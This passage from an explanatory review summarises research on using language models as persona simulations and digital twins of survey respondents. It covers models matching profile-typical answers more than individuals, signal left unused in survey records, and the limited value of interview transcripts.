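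A model can give different people different answers and still fail to match each person's own views. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built personas from 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona contained the person's country, nine facts such as age and health, and their answers to 21 questions about values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini then answered 15 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration and religion.

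A regression on the persona explained 19% of the variation in the real answers. The persona produced 3.2 times as much variation in Gemini's answers and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5 mini's. Both models were therefore giving something like the typical answer for each profile rather than repeating the item mean, but their answers depended on the profile much more than the real answers did.

| Correlation with | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini | Real people |
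|---|---|---|---|
| Typical answer for the profile | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| The person behind the profile | 0.28 | 0.26 | |

The models' answers were closer to the profile's typical answer than those of real people with that profile. This closeness appears to explain nearly all of the models' match with individuals. If a model's answers contained no information about a person beyond the profile, their expected correlation with that person's answers would be the product of the two figures in the first row, which is 0.59 × 0.44 = 0.26 for Gemini and 0.55 × 0.44 = 0.24 for GPT-5 mini. The observed correlations are only 0.02 higher.

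Asking a model the same question again does not recover the individual's own views. Suchecki and Florès asked GPT-5 mini the same questions three times for each of 1,000 personas, and the variation between runs was only 12% of the variation among people that the persona does not explain.

How much a persona could explain varies widely with the question. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) ran regressions on ten sets of human judgements about texts, such as how toxic or polite a message was. Facts about the people making the judgements explained at most 10.6% of the variation. For votes in the 2012 American presidential election, similar facts together with people's attitudes and behaviour explained 72%.

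Hu and Collier then tested language models on questions from the same election survey. One of the best captured about 81% of what a regression could explain, but even the best models gained almost nothing from the persona when the regression explained less than 10%. The models date from 2023, but the procedure is still useful. An evaluator with some human answers can run the regression before the simulation, and if it explains very little, the persona will probably not help much.

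### Missing information or unused information

When a model fails to predict a person's answers, the persona may lack the necessary information, or the model may not use it. Ahn and colleagues don't claim to settle which is the main cause. Better interviews or surveys can supply missing information, but getting the model to use information already in the persona requires a better model or prompt.

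The study also used ridge regression, a linear regression that keeps its coefficients small to avoid fitting chance patterns in the data. For each question, the regression was fitted to the records and answers of some participants, then used to predict the answers of others. Its de-meaned R² was 9.00% in the mega-study and 15.35% in Twin-2K-500, compared with 4.44% and 5.28% for the language models.

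The comparison was uneven because the regression had other people's answers to the test question. But it predicted each person's answer using only that person's record, which shows that the Twin-2K-500 records contained at least ten points of signal that GPT-4.1 mini did not use. The regression still fell 46 points short of the ceiling. The records may lack the information needed to close that gap, or a linear method may be unable to find it.

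Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, provide more evidence of unused information. They used Twin-2K-500 questions about whether a person would buy a product at a given price. Their method used 20 people's answers about 20 products to find which parts of a record mattered. It selected seven earlier questions, about restraint in spending and interest in distinctive brands, and produced written rules for applying them.

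Replacing the full record with this selection raised GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on 30 new people and 20 new products from 57.3% to 62.3% in one wave of the survey and from 55.8% to 62.6% in the other. People agreed with their own earlier answers 85% of the time. The selection added no facts about anyone, so the model had not been making good use of the full record. But some of the gain could have come from better estimates of how often people in general buy things. Subtracting each item's mean would separate that from better predictions of how each person differs from the average.

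By contrast, a full interview transcript barely improved GPT-5's predictions of people's answers in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026). A language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, and the participants then said what they would do in 25 dilemmas with no correct answer. GPT-5 scored 40.0% with the transcript and 39.2% with no information about the person. Always giving the other participants' most common answer would have scored 40.7%.

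Su and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 examine 453 of the wrong predictions. For 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's real choice from the alternatives. A model may overlook the same subtle clues as the model it is checking, so it would help to have people read the transcripts too. The transcripts did help GPT-5 identify people's Myers-Briggs personality types, raising its accuracy from 33% to 54%. An interview can evidently reveal what someone is like without revealing what they would do in a particular dilemma.

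An evaluator can test why a model fails to match a person by giving it the relevant information in a simpler form. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) did this with a 60-question personality test. GPT-4 and three open models answered as the person who wrote a set of Facebook posts, but they did not consistently do better with the posts than without them. They did better for people near the middle of each trait than for people at the extremes, as one would expect if their predictions were close to the average. When the models received the person's trait scores instead of the posts, GPT-4 could turn the scores into fairly consistent answers, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. This suggests that either GPT-4 mostly had trouble inferring personality from the posts, or the posts did not contain that information.

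The equivalent test for opinions adds the person's earlier answer to a closely related question to the record. If the predictions improve sharply, the original record probably lacked the relevant information. If they don't, more interviews are unlikely to improve that model's predictions.
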